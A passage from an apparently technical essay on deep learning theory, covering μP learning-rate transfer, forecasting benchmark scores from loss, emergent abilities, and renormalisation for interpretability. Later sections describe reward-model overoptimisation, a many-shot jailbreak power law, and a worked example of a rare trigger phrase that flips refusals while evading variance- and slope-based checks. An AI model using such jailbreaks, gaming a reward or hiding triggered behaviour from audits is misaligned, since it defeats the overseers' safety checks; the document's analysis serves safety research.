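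For blocks too complicated to analyse, Roberts and Yaida suggest combining theory with measurement. A developer uses small networks to measure the size of a block's output and how strongly it correlates with the input. The theory then gives an equation for the multipliers that keep the signal's size constant in a large network.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

The clearest engineering use of these limits is choosing learning rates. The best learning rate normally changes with width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the best rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Wide networks trained at the narrow network's best rate did very badly or diverged. Trying many learning rates on a very large model took too much compute, so developers often had to guess.

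A small example from the same paper shows the cause. Take a network with one input x and n hidden units but no nonlinear step, so that its output is x times the sum of the products VᵢUᵢ. Under the standard scaling, each first-layer weight Uᵢ starts with variance 1 and each last-layer weight Vᵢ with variance 1/n. One step at a learning rate of 1 adds θUᵢ to Vᵢ and θVᵢ to Uᵢ, where θ depends on the error. The step to V changes the output by

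θx(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²) ≈ θnx,

which is 32 times as large at a width of 8,192 as at 256. Dividing the learning rate by n would fix this, but the step to U would then change the output by only about θx/n. The first layer of a very wide network would hardly learn at all.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives each layer its own scaling. In this example, V starts with variance 1/n² and has a learning rate of 1/n, while U has a learning rate of n. The two steps then change the output by

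(θ/n) × n × x = θx and θn × n × (1/n²) × x = θx,

so both layers contribute equally at every width. This is the rich limit again, with the scaling worked out for every layer. A developer can search for good settings on a small model and copy them to a large one, much as an engineer uses a scale model with the same Reynolds number.

Yang and colleagues tested this on language models. For BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, they tried 256 combinations of settings on a version with 13 million parameters. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The copied settings gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. Copying settings under the standard scaling made training diverge. For the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 design, they searched on a model with 40 million parameters, using 7 percent of the compute of the final training run.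 The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and on their benchmarks it was comparable to a published model twice its size.

The models in the GPT-3 comparison differed in more than how their settings were chosen. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the model with copied settings needed higher numerical precision to avoid diverging. A translation experiment gives better evidence, although its models were much smaller. It repeated the whole search 25 times for each method, with equal computing budgets that allowed either 64 trials on a quarter-width model or five at full size. The median translation score was 35.33 with settings copied from the small model and 35.00 with settings tuned directly at full size.

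The method did not transfer every setting. Settings that prevent a model from memorising its data, such as dropout and weight decay, depend on the amount of data as well as the width, so Yang and colleagues did not expect them to transfer. The best spread of starting weights did not carry over well between depths. They also recommended minimums for the small model, including a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps. They derived the scaling rules but found these minimums by experiment.

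### Why the transfer works

Yang and colleagues pointed out that the derivation also left a puzzle. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but if its outputs matched too, the large model would be unnecessary. The best learning rate must therefore converge much sooner than the loss as width grows, which the infinite-width limit alone does not imply.

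Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that in linear networks the best learning rate under μP approaches a non-zero constant as the width grows, and that this fails under the standard scaling. Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, showed in artificial examples that such convergence need not save much computation. They conjecture that when it does, the reason is that only a few directions in weight space determine the best learning rate. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites work by Noci and colleagues in which μP kept sharpness nearly the same across widths. Since sharpness limits the usable learning rate, this may help explain why the best rate changes little with width.

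Experiments on language models have cast doubt on the original derivation of μP. It assumes that the number of training steps and the dataset stay fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas real runs have far more steps than units per layer. It also assumes that each weight update aligns with the activations it acts on, so that the sum of its n contributions grows in proportion to n rather than √n. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that this alignment holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, a suitable form of weight decay seems to do more to keep the updates in proportion. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also describes recent findings that μP helps mainly early in training, unless developers adjust the weight decay.

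Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which parts of the recipe matter. They used small GPT-style models and AdamW, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. In this setting μP differs from the standard scaling in four ways:

| Setting | Standard scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | falls as 1/n | constant |
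| Starting variance of the last layer | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate in normalisation layers | falls as 1/n | constant |
| Attention scores, for heads of size d | divided by √d | divided by d |

They trained models with all 16 combinations. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, accounted for nearly the whole difference. Raising only its learning rate made the standard scaling transfer about as well as μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the instabilities of the standard scaling. This layer looks up one row per token and does not sum over the width, so it never needed the smaller learning rate. The derivation was right to correct this layer, but its three other corrections hardly mattered here.

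Kalra and Barkeshli also measure how much a wrong learning rate raises the loss. Near the best value, the loss rises with the square of the error in log η, so small errors raise it only slightly. If a developer uses the infinite-width optimum at a finite width n, the resulting increase, as a fraction of the loss above its floor, varies as n^κ. In their μP runs κ was about −2.6, so doubling the width cut this fraction roughly sixfold. This exponent is fitted and can change with the training recipe. When they kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, weight decay made the loss easier to fit but the transfer less robust.

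μP therefore gives a developer a good point prediction of the learning rate, but its range of validity comes mostly from experiments. The prediction can fail outside the settings where people have tested it. *LpWM* (2026), which applied μP to models that predict how a scene will change, reports that learning rates transferred most of the time. A poor learning rate usually shows up during training, before anyone relies on the model.

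### Does a theory have to start from first principles?

Simon and colleagues accept that theorists need provisional assumptions about weights and training, but want those assumptions to "ultimately be explained from first principles". The history of μP supports this. Fitting the best learning rate against width under the standard scaling would not have revealed that different layers need different rules, and a wide model with the best single learning rate still did worse than one with μP. A derivation could also settle questions that the data leave open, such as which of several scaling curves that fit equally well to trust at 300 times the compute.

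Developers, however, plan their largest training runs with scaling laws whose exponents nobody has derived for realistic models, just as engineers sized pipes with Blasius's empirical formula. Misha Belkin, a theorist quoted in Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023), thinks that managing AI risk requires a mathematical theory of deep learning, by which he means finding measurable quantities and describing their patterns "rather than proving rigorous theorems". Kalra and Barkeshli add that anyone who has fitted a law for the best learning rate can rewrite it as a scaling rule under which the best rate hardly changes. A derived rule is then preferable only if it transfers better than the fitted one.

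Sceptics also point out that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the networks worth explaining are recent, that other sciences took as long, and that partial theories are already useful. Roberts and Yaida compare deep learning to the steam engine. Engineers greatly improved the engine using laws of thermodynamics drawn from careful observation, and only later did Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs derive those laws from the motion of molecules. The example supports both sides, since engineers didn't need the derivation to build better engines, but it led to predictions that helped convince scientists that atoms exist.

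A derivation supports a guarantee only to the extent that its assumptions have been checked. In the lazy regime this is easy, because one can measure how far the hidden activations moved during training. If they barely moved, the kernel formula applies. For μP, researchers checked the alignment assumption and found that it fails for most of training. The rule still works, but the evidence for it now comes from experiments, so a developer can't cite the derivation as proof of the range over which the rule holds.

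Much of this theory relies on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis. When engineers compute the flow of air around a wing, they replace continuous space with a grid, and a finer grid gives a smaller error but takes more computation. The hypothesis is that real networks are likewise rough, noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, and that finite size typically hurts performance and is worth accepting only because it saves data, time, memory and computation. Refuting it would require showing that finite size has a general benefit that cannot be obtained in any other way.

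Some evidence favours this view. Yang and colleagues trained four-layer transformers under μP at widths from 256 to 32,768 with the same settings, and the wider models matched or beat the narrower ones at almost every point in training, though they ran each width only once. Feature learning does not require finite width. It appears only at finite width in Roberts and Yaida's expansion, but the rich limit has it at infinite width too. Similarly, large training steps steer networks away from sharp regions and sometimes improve their performance on new data, but the central flow reproduces that effect with a smooth path and an explicit penalty on sharpness.

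If the hypothesis is right, theorists could in principle calculate what an infinite network does and then bound how far a real network departs from it. Numerical analysts do something similar for many equations when they solve them on a grid and bound the error in terms of the grid spacing. Nobody has yet found such a bound for a trained transformer or stated the hypothesis precisely enough to prove it.

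## Going from loss to what a model can and will do

Loss measures a model's average prediction error on ordinary text, while buyers and regulators care about particular tasks and about conduct. Even if we knew a future model's loss exactly, from a fitted law or a complete theory, we would not know whether the model could pass a medical exam or would refuse to help a poisoner. Predicting these from loss takes further laws, which are weaker than the laws for loss itself.

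### Two curves in a row

Developers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The usual way to forecast a benchmark score joins two fitted curves. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper about filtering web text for training, gives a typical version. Its first curve is the familiar power law from compute to loss, with a floor. Its second is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns loss L into a score. One common form is

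score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where c is the score from pure guessing, L₀ the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and perfection, and k the steepness. Small models supply the points for both curves.

On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25. If k is 10 and L₀ is 1.8, a model with a loss of 2.2 scores 26 percent, one with 1.8 scores 62.5 percent, and one with 1.4 scores 99 percent. Because the curve is steep in the middle, a small error in the predicted loss there becomes a large error in the predicted score. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and data, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.750 with one set of constants and 1.848 with the other, which correspond to scores of 72 and 54 percent.

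On the flat part of the curve, the problem is random error. At a loss of 2.2, the score is only 1.3 points above guessing, while the random error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points. If all the small models lie on this part, the developer can learn almost nothing from their scores about where the curve will start to rise.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the method assumes average loss is enough to predict the score on every task and that a logistic curve describes the relation. The first assumption is doubtful, because a model could get better at predicting legal text and worse at predicting chemistry while its average loss stayed the same. Some researchers therefore use the loss on the task's own correct answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, whose small models need about 1 percent of the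 large model's compute.

But even that loss does not determine a multiple-choice score. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30, which means a loss of 1.20. The model picks the right answer if the other three options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but a wrong one if they get 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, though the loss is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that this way of scoring is a main reason why the abilities of the largest models have been hard to forecast.

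Researchers can also fit the score directly to compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared the two approaches by fitting curves to the scores of models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicting the scores of larger ones. The curves that used loss often fit the smaller models better, but the direct curves gave better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a successful direct forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

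### How often scores scale smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often a simple law holds. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and looked for those where the score closely followed

y = a e^(cx) + b,

where y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks did, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

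The choice of held-out text also mattered. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, two large text collections. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to do better for a given loss when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to do better, even though the models and their answers were the same.

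They then compared their results on ten tasks with those of a second study. Three tasks followed clearly different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. Another task, BoolQ, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

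The 39 percent applies to one collection of models and tasks, and the rate could differ for others. Lourie and colleagues say better methods may make such laws more dependable. For now, a developer has to show that scores on a task scale regularly before extrapolating them, and even an established trend can reverse. For example, the GPT-4 report includes a task about judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

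The link between loss and ability is much tighter when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal pretraining loss had about equal abilities, despite differences in size, settings, architecture and tokenizer. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore use loss to compare design choices more confidently than someone comparing models from different companies.

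### Using other people's models

Training a family of small models for every forecast is expensive. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this by using about 100 models that others had already released. Their developers had used different data and recipes, so no single curve from compute to score could fit them all. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests that a few hidden abilities account for most of the differences. With only one such ability, the approach amounts to

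ability = u + v × log(compute),

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(w × ability + b))).

The constants u and v are specific to a family of models and describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into ability, while w and b are specific to a task. If one family needs ten times as much compute as another to reach the same ability, a curve based on ability can fit both families, whereas a curve based on compute will mispredict at least one.

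Ruan's team found that several abilities other researchers had described as appearing suddenly followed smooth S-curves, which could be predicted from small models. The team also used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks to predict accurately how well it would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. These predictions are useful but more limited than a forecast made before training. The simpler scores come from the finished model, and a new family's efficiency is unknown until someone has trained and tested some of its members. The hidden abilities are also estimated from a particular set of benchmarks, so a skill that none of those benchmarks requires may follow a different curve.

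The research group Epoch AI uses a similar idea for its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number and relates that number to each score through a logistic curve.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that many abilities were missing in smaller language models and present in larger ones, and they called these abilities emergent. Scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. If dangerous skills appear in this way, tests on small models will give no warning of them. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer.

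Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer. If errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^20. Since the loss on each token is L = −ln p, this equals e^(−20L). Now suppose that the loss on these tokens halves whenever compute grows tenfold:

| Compute | Loss per answer token | Each token right (p) | Whole answer right (p^20) |
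|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The first two models would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions, although the second predicts each token much better than the first. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved much more smoothly under a scoring rule that gave partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks just by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

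A developer who measures p in small models can therefore sometimes forecast a jump in accuracy on whole answers. But the forecast becomes less precise as answers get longer. At a loss of 0.1, a 10 percent error in the loss moves the predicted score for a 20-token answer from 14 percent to either 11 or 17 percent. For a 200-token answer, the same error changes it by a factor of about seven.

A model that goes from 0.03 to 37 percent has gained an ability that matters in practice, even though p rose smoothly. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a cyberattack that needs 20 successful steps fails if any one of them fails.

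Some jumps remain even after researchers change the score. In 2024 Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. Lourie and colleagues cite later work that describes some improvements as "stubbornly emergent". One possible reason is that a network learns a new method at some point. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer word sequences, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a task requires a method that none of the small models has learned, their token probabilities may contain no sign that a larger model will solve it. A score of zero in small models is therefore weak evidence that a large one will lack a dangerous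 ability. A smooth rise in p is good evidence of what larger models will do only while the models keep using the same method.

### Equal loss, unequal abilities

The laws described so far mostly concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Pretraining loss cannot reflect this second stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point against using loss alone to limit AI development. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, compares losses that OpenAI published with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

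| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The losses of the first three models differ by at most 0.002, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Measurement error cannot explain such a gap. Epoch AI's public index, which uses a somewhat different set of benchmarks, puts GPT-4o at 128.8 and o3 at 147.1, and their 90 percent intervals are nowhere near overlapping. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have gained about 14 points a year on that index, so the difference is worth more than a year of progress. (Part of it comes from the extra computation that o3 spends on each answer, which reinforcement learning taught it to use well.)

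GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored higher, as expected for two models without this kind of reasoning training. It still scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most. This is a tendency in the data rather than a proven bound, but it matters for safety because guaranteeing that a model lacks a dangerous ability requires an upper limit on what it can do.

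In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for loss as a measure of intelligence. He thinks the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. That is compatible with Kaplan's figures if pretraining determines how much intelligence there is to harness. But the amount harnessed can change a lot while loss stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, though a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison. Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153 over the same period. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

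Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the improvement that pretraining loss doesn't account for. Ivanov fitted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released over 18 months, as a linear function of pretraining loss and release date. The fit explained 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best such models improved. But release date is only a proxy for better reinforcement learning and everything else that developers improved outside pretraining, and those improvements could speed up or stop. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

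Loss can also mislead by making a capable model look bad. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives zero probability to any token containing it. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, no matter how capable it is otherwise.

### What equal performance leaves open

GPT-4o and o3 are easy to tell apart by testing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which networks perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways. Usually, many settings of the weights reach the same low loss, and some of them use different methods that give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

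Suppose every dangerous request in a chatbot's training data contains at least one word from a list of a hundred, and no harmless request contains any. One network learns to refuse requests that would lead to harm, and another learns to refuse requests that contain a listed word. The two networks can have identical training losses and identical scores on any number of new requests from the same source. But if a user makes a dangerous request without using any of the listed words, only the first network will refuse it.

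Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot assure the safety of capable, widely used systems, and that we need a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure and, through it, the network's behaviour in other settings. A statistical bound based on randomly drawn requests still holds for either network as long as the requests come from the same source. But the test does not establish the bound for a different source, and a general-purpose chatbot keeps receiving requests from new ones.

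One might hope to fix this by adding training data that distinguish the two networks. A second argument suggests that this may not be enough. It uses singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights can do the same job. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it with each example. After n examples, the cost of a solution (the negative logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant) is approximately

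nℓ + λ ln n,

where ℓ is the solution's loss and λ measures its complexity. Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lower cost. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a cruder one, but its λ is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, its better accuracy saves 10 units of cost, while its complexity adds 92, so the crude solution wins easily. The intended one takes the lead only after about 117,000 examples. If the crude solution is the list of forbidden words, learning can prefer it even though the data already show that it is worse.

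Watanabe's formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning with many examples, and ordinary training works differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the connection between the two as a hypothesis, with some support from experiments on small networks. The formula also doesn't imply that unsafe solutions are simpler than safe ones. It shows how a network could end up with the wrong solution, but not how often this happens.

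The main reply is that training reaches only a few of the many solutions with equal loss. Simon and colleagues cite universal behaviour as evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible, since networks with different designs often have similar inductive biases and develop similar internal representations. Mayilvahanan's result fits this view, because architecture made little difference to ability when the data stayed the same. If training does narrow the possibilities this much, studying one model can tell us a lot about others.

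The evidence is mixed, however. Chughtai and colleagues found in 2023 that small networks trained on the same algebra problems all used methods from one family, but which methods they used varied with the random starting weights. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites 2023 experiments in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on later tasks. Universal tendencies therefore support predictions about a typical network, but they would support a guarantee only if they ruled out every remaining dangerous solution. Models can also agree because they share a fault. For example, if a hundred networks all rely on the same list of words, they will all fail on the same rephrased request.

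### Ability and disposition

A model's abilities are what it can do if its instructions and training bring them out, and its dispositions are what it tends to do in the situations it encounters. A chatbot that gives no recipe for a poison may be unable to produce one or may be refusing to, and it will get the same score on a test of dangerous knowledge either way.

A training error can reverse what a model tends to do while leaving its abilities intact, as happened at OpenAI in 2019. A team was training a version of GPT-2 on human ratings when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to rate lowest.

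Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning is also the stage that teaches models to be honest and harmless, so pretraining loss cannot show whether that training succeeded. The training can fail in practice. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

Researchers have found some regularities in how models behave, but these hold over much narrower ranges than the regularities in loss. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested honesty with 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions. Larger models were generally less truthful, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. This trend did not hold when the training method changed. The GPT-4 report describes GPT-4 as only slightly better than its predecessor on these questions before training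 on human ratings, but much better afterwards.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton came closer to a law in 2022, for what happens when a model pursues an imperfect measure of what people want. Their measure was a reward model, a network that learns to predict ratings. In one experiment, a program generated n answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The true quality of the chosen answer changed by

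d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β are fitted constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, true quality peaks when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point, the reward model's scores keep rising while true quality falls. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with a logarithm fitted better. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so they could be forecast to some extent. But a larger reward model stood in for the human raters throughout, and the law describes average quality rather than any particular kind of misconduct.

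In 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic reported a power law for refusal. They filled a prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then added a real request. The model's loss on a harmful answer fell as a power of the number of invented conversations, up to a few hundred. The pattern appeared in models from several developers. Further safety training raised the level at which the curve started but hardly changed its exponent, so an attacker needed more examples but the weakness remained. The law predicts well how this attack improves as the prompt gets longer, but it puts no limit on what a different attack could do.

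## Simplifying a trained network with a bounded error

A curve fitted to past attacks cannot provide a limit that holds against new ones. Such a limit would have to be derived from the trained network itself, for example by simplifying the network and proving a limit on how much the discarded details can affect its behaviour. Physicists have done this for some materials with renormalisation, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues also used to explain scaling laws. Some researchers want to adapt it to trained networks.

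### Removing every second spin

Renormalisation repeats two steps. The first averages over the finest-scale variables, which leaves a description in terms of the others. The second rescales that description so it has the same form as before but different constants. How the constants change from round to round shows which details matter at large scales.

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model of a magnet. It consists of a long row of atoms, each with a spin s that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and the probability of any arrangement is proportional to

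exp(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)).

The coupling K measures how strong this tendency is, and it rises as the magnet gets colder. To remove s₂, we add up the probabilities for its two possible values. Since s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, this gives the factor

e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃)),

which is 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would favour agreement by a factor of e^(2K′). The two descriptions therefore match if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, or

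K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

Removing s₄, s₆ and so on in the same way leaves half the spins. If we renumber these 1, 2, 3 and so on, they form an Ising chain with K′ in place of K. The surviving spins have exactly the same joint probabilities in this chain as in the original.

A magnetic field adds a term h(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …), which pushes every spin slightly towards pointing up. For a weak field, the same calculation gives h′ ≈ h(1 + tanh 2K). Starting from K = 1 and h = 0.01, five rounds have this effect:

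| Spacing of remaining spins | Coupling K | Field h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.114 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.072 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.074 |

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under this procedure and irrelevant if it shrinks. Here the field is relevant and the coupling is irrelevant, even though the field started out a hundred times smaller. A quantity's size at the fine scale can therefore be a poor guide to how much it matters at the coarse scale.

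The chain also provides a worst-case bound. Without a field, spins 32 or more places away can affect a given spin only through the two spins exactly 32 places to its left and right. Forcing both of those to point up raises the chance that the middle spin points up only from 50 to 50.02 percent. This bound holds for every arrangement of the distant spins, including one that an adversary picks, so the chain has a separation of scales. But with K = 3, forcing the same two spins up would raise the chance to 99.4 percent. The separation therefore depends on K, and renormalisation only lets us calculate whether it exists.

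The calculation is harder on a square grid. Removing a spin there links all four of its neighbours, partly through a term that involves all four at once, and further rounds add links over longer distances. The result is still exact but no longer simple. Greenspan and colleagues point out that cutting the long-range links makes the result simple again, but only approximate. The error from cutting them then needs a bound.

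### What would take the place of spins

A trained network has no obvious spins or distance between its parts. Greenspan and colleagues call their programme for adapting the method scale-aware interpretability. To apply it, a researcher would first choose a set of features, which can be any quantities computed from the inputs, weights, activations or gradients, such as a direction in activation space. They would also need a scale that orders the features from coarse to fine, with a cutoff between those to keep and those to discard. Finally, they would choose an observable, such as the probability of a dangerous answer, and set an error budget for it.

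The method should then return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter for that observable, and a proof that disturbances affecting only the other features stay within the error budget. Greenspan and colleagues say they want this to cover improbable but potentially catastrophic disturbances. But the probabilistic version they consider achievable concerns the joint distribution of coarse and fine features. It can limit how often the discarded features have a large effect, but it does not rule out rare cases where they do.

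The existence of a suitable scale is also a conjecture. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that training sorts features into a hierarchy and stops at some finest level. They cite as evidence gaps in the eigenvalues of kernels (the similarity functions from the theory of very wide networks) and directions in which activations hardly vary. In an earlier roadmap for the programme, Lauren Greenspan notes that physical theories are so clean because their scales are many orders of magnitude apart, and that networks lack this separation. Greenspan also leaves open whether a notion as abstract as deception would appear among the features.

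Some tools already simplify networks at an adjustable resolution. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. An entry that stands for scientists in general in a small dictionary may split into separate entries for Einstein and Turing in a larger one. But different training runs can produce different dictionaries, and nothing bounds the effect of what the dictionary leaves out.

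Renormalisation in the strict sense has worked on very wide networks. By the formula given earlier, such a network learns the fraction λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P) of pattern k from P examples, where κ is the noise. In 2025 Howard and colleagues averaged over the patterns that the network could hardly learn and found that, to a first approximation, this adds their λ's to κ to give a new effective noise.

Suppose κ is 0.05, P is 100, and there are 10,000 fine patterns with a λ of 0.00001 each. The network learns only about 2 percent of each fine pattern, but together they raise the effective noise from 0.05 to 0.15. For a coarser pattern with a λ of 0.001, this lowers the fraction learned from 67 to 40 percent. Deleting the fine patterns would miss this drop, which renormalising captures approximately. According to Greenspan and colleagues, the method predicts how the average error falls with more data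 on many real datasets. It covers only averages, though, and only networks that learn no new features.

*Renormalization Redux*, an essay from the same research group, discusses experiments by Berman and colleagues on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The renormalised descriptions predicted better than the infinite-width theory they corrected, but the essay expresses doubt that this will carry over to tasks that require a network to learn new features. MNIST is unusual in that correlations between pixels are nearly enough to solve it.

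Greenspan and colleagues propose several tests for any future method. Researchers could disturb the discarded features and check whether the observable stays within the error budget. They could train networks on artificial data with a known hierarchy and check whether the method recovers it. They could also check whether the ranking of features changes smoothly as the cutoff moves. These tests can refute a claimed separation of scales, but passing them proves a bound only if the tests cover every disturbance that could occur.

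### A rare detail that changes the answer

The most serious objection is that harmful behaviour may depend on the details that such a method would discard. Many ways of simplifying a network rank directions by variance, which is an average over ordinary inputs. A direction that is almost always zero has almost no variance, so these methods rank it low even if it can do great damage on the rare inputs that activate it.

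Suppose a network decides whether to refuse a request from two internal numbers, x and y. The first is 10 for dangerous requests and −10 for harmless ones, which are equally common. The second is 1 if the request contains a certain odd phrase, which happens once in a million requests, and 0 otherwise. The network refuses if the score

x − 30y

is positive. Without the phrase it always decides correctly. With the phrase, a dangerous request scores −20, so the network complies.

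| Direction | Share of activation variance | Typical effect on score | Largest effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 99.999999% | 10 | 10 |
| y | 0.000001% | 0.03 | 30 |

(The typical effect is the direction's standard deviation times its weight in the score.) A method that keeps the directions with the most variance would discard y. The simplified network would agree with the real one on all but one in two million requests, since the phrase changes the decision only when the request is dangerous. The discarded part changes the score with a probability of one in a million, so a probabilistic bound would also hold, but an attacker who knows the phrase would still succeed every time.

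Greenspan and colleagues anticipate this problem. They borrow the physicists' term "dangerously irrelevant" for a feature that shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a definite effect on large-scale behaviour. They propose choosing observables that properly constrain the features, so that a feature's relevance depends on its effect on safety rather than on its variance. They also accept that some failures may reveal cases where worst-case guarantees are inherently impossible.

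This answer is right in principle and works in the example. If the observable is the score and the error budget is 5, y fails the worst-case condition because setting it to 1 changes the score by 30. The developer would have to keep y, and would then find the problem. Even ranking by sensitivity would be enough here, since a small change in y changes the score 30 times as much as the same change in x.

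A small change to the network would defeat that check. If y instead contributes −60 × max(0, y − 0.5) to the score, the contribution is still −30 when y is 1, but the slope is zero when y is near 0. Changing y slightly on ordinary requests, even by its standard deviation of 0.001, would then have no effect on the score. To find the danger, the tester would have to know that some input can push y to 1.

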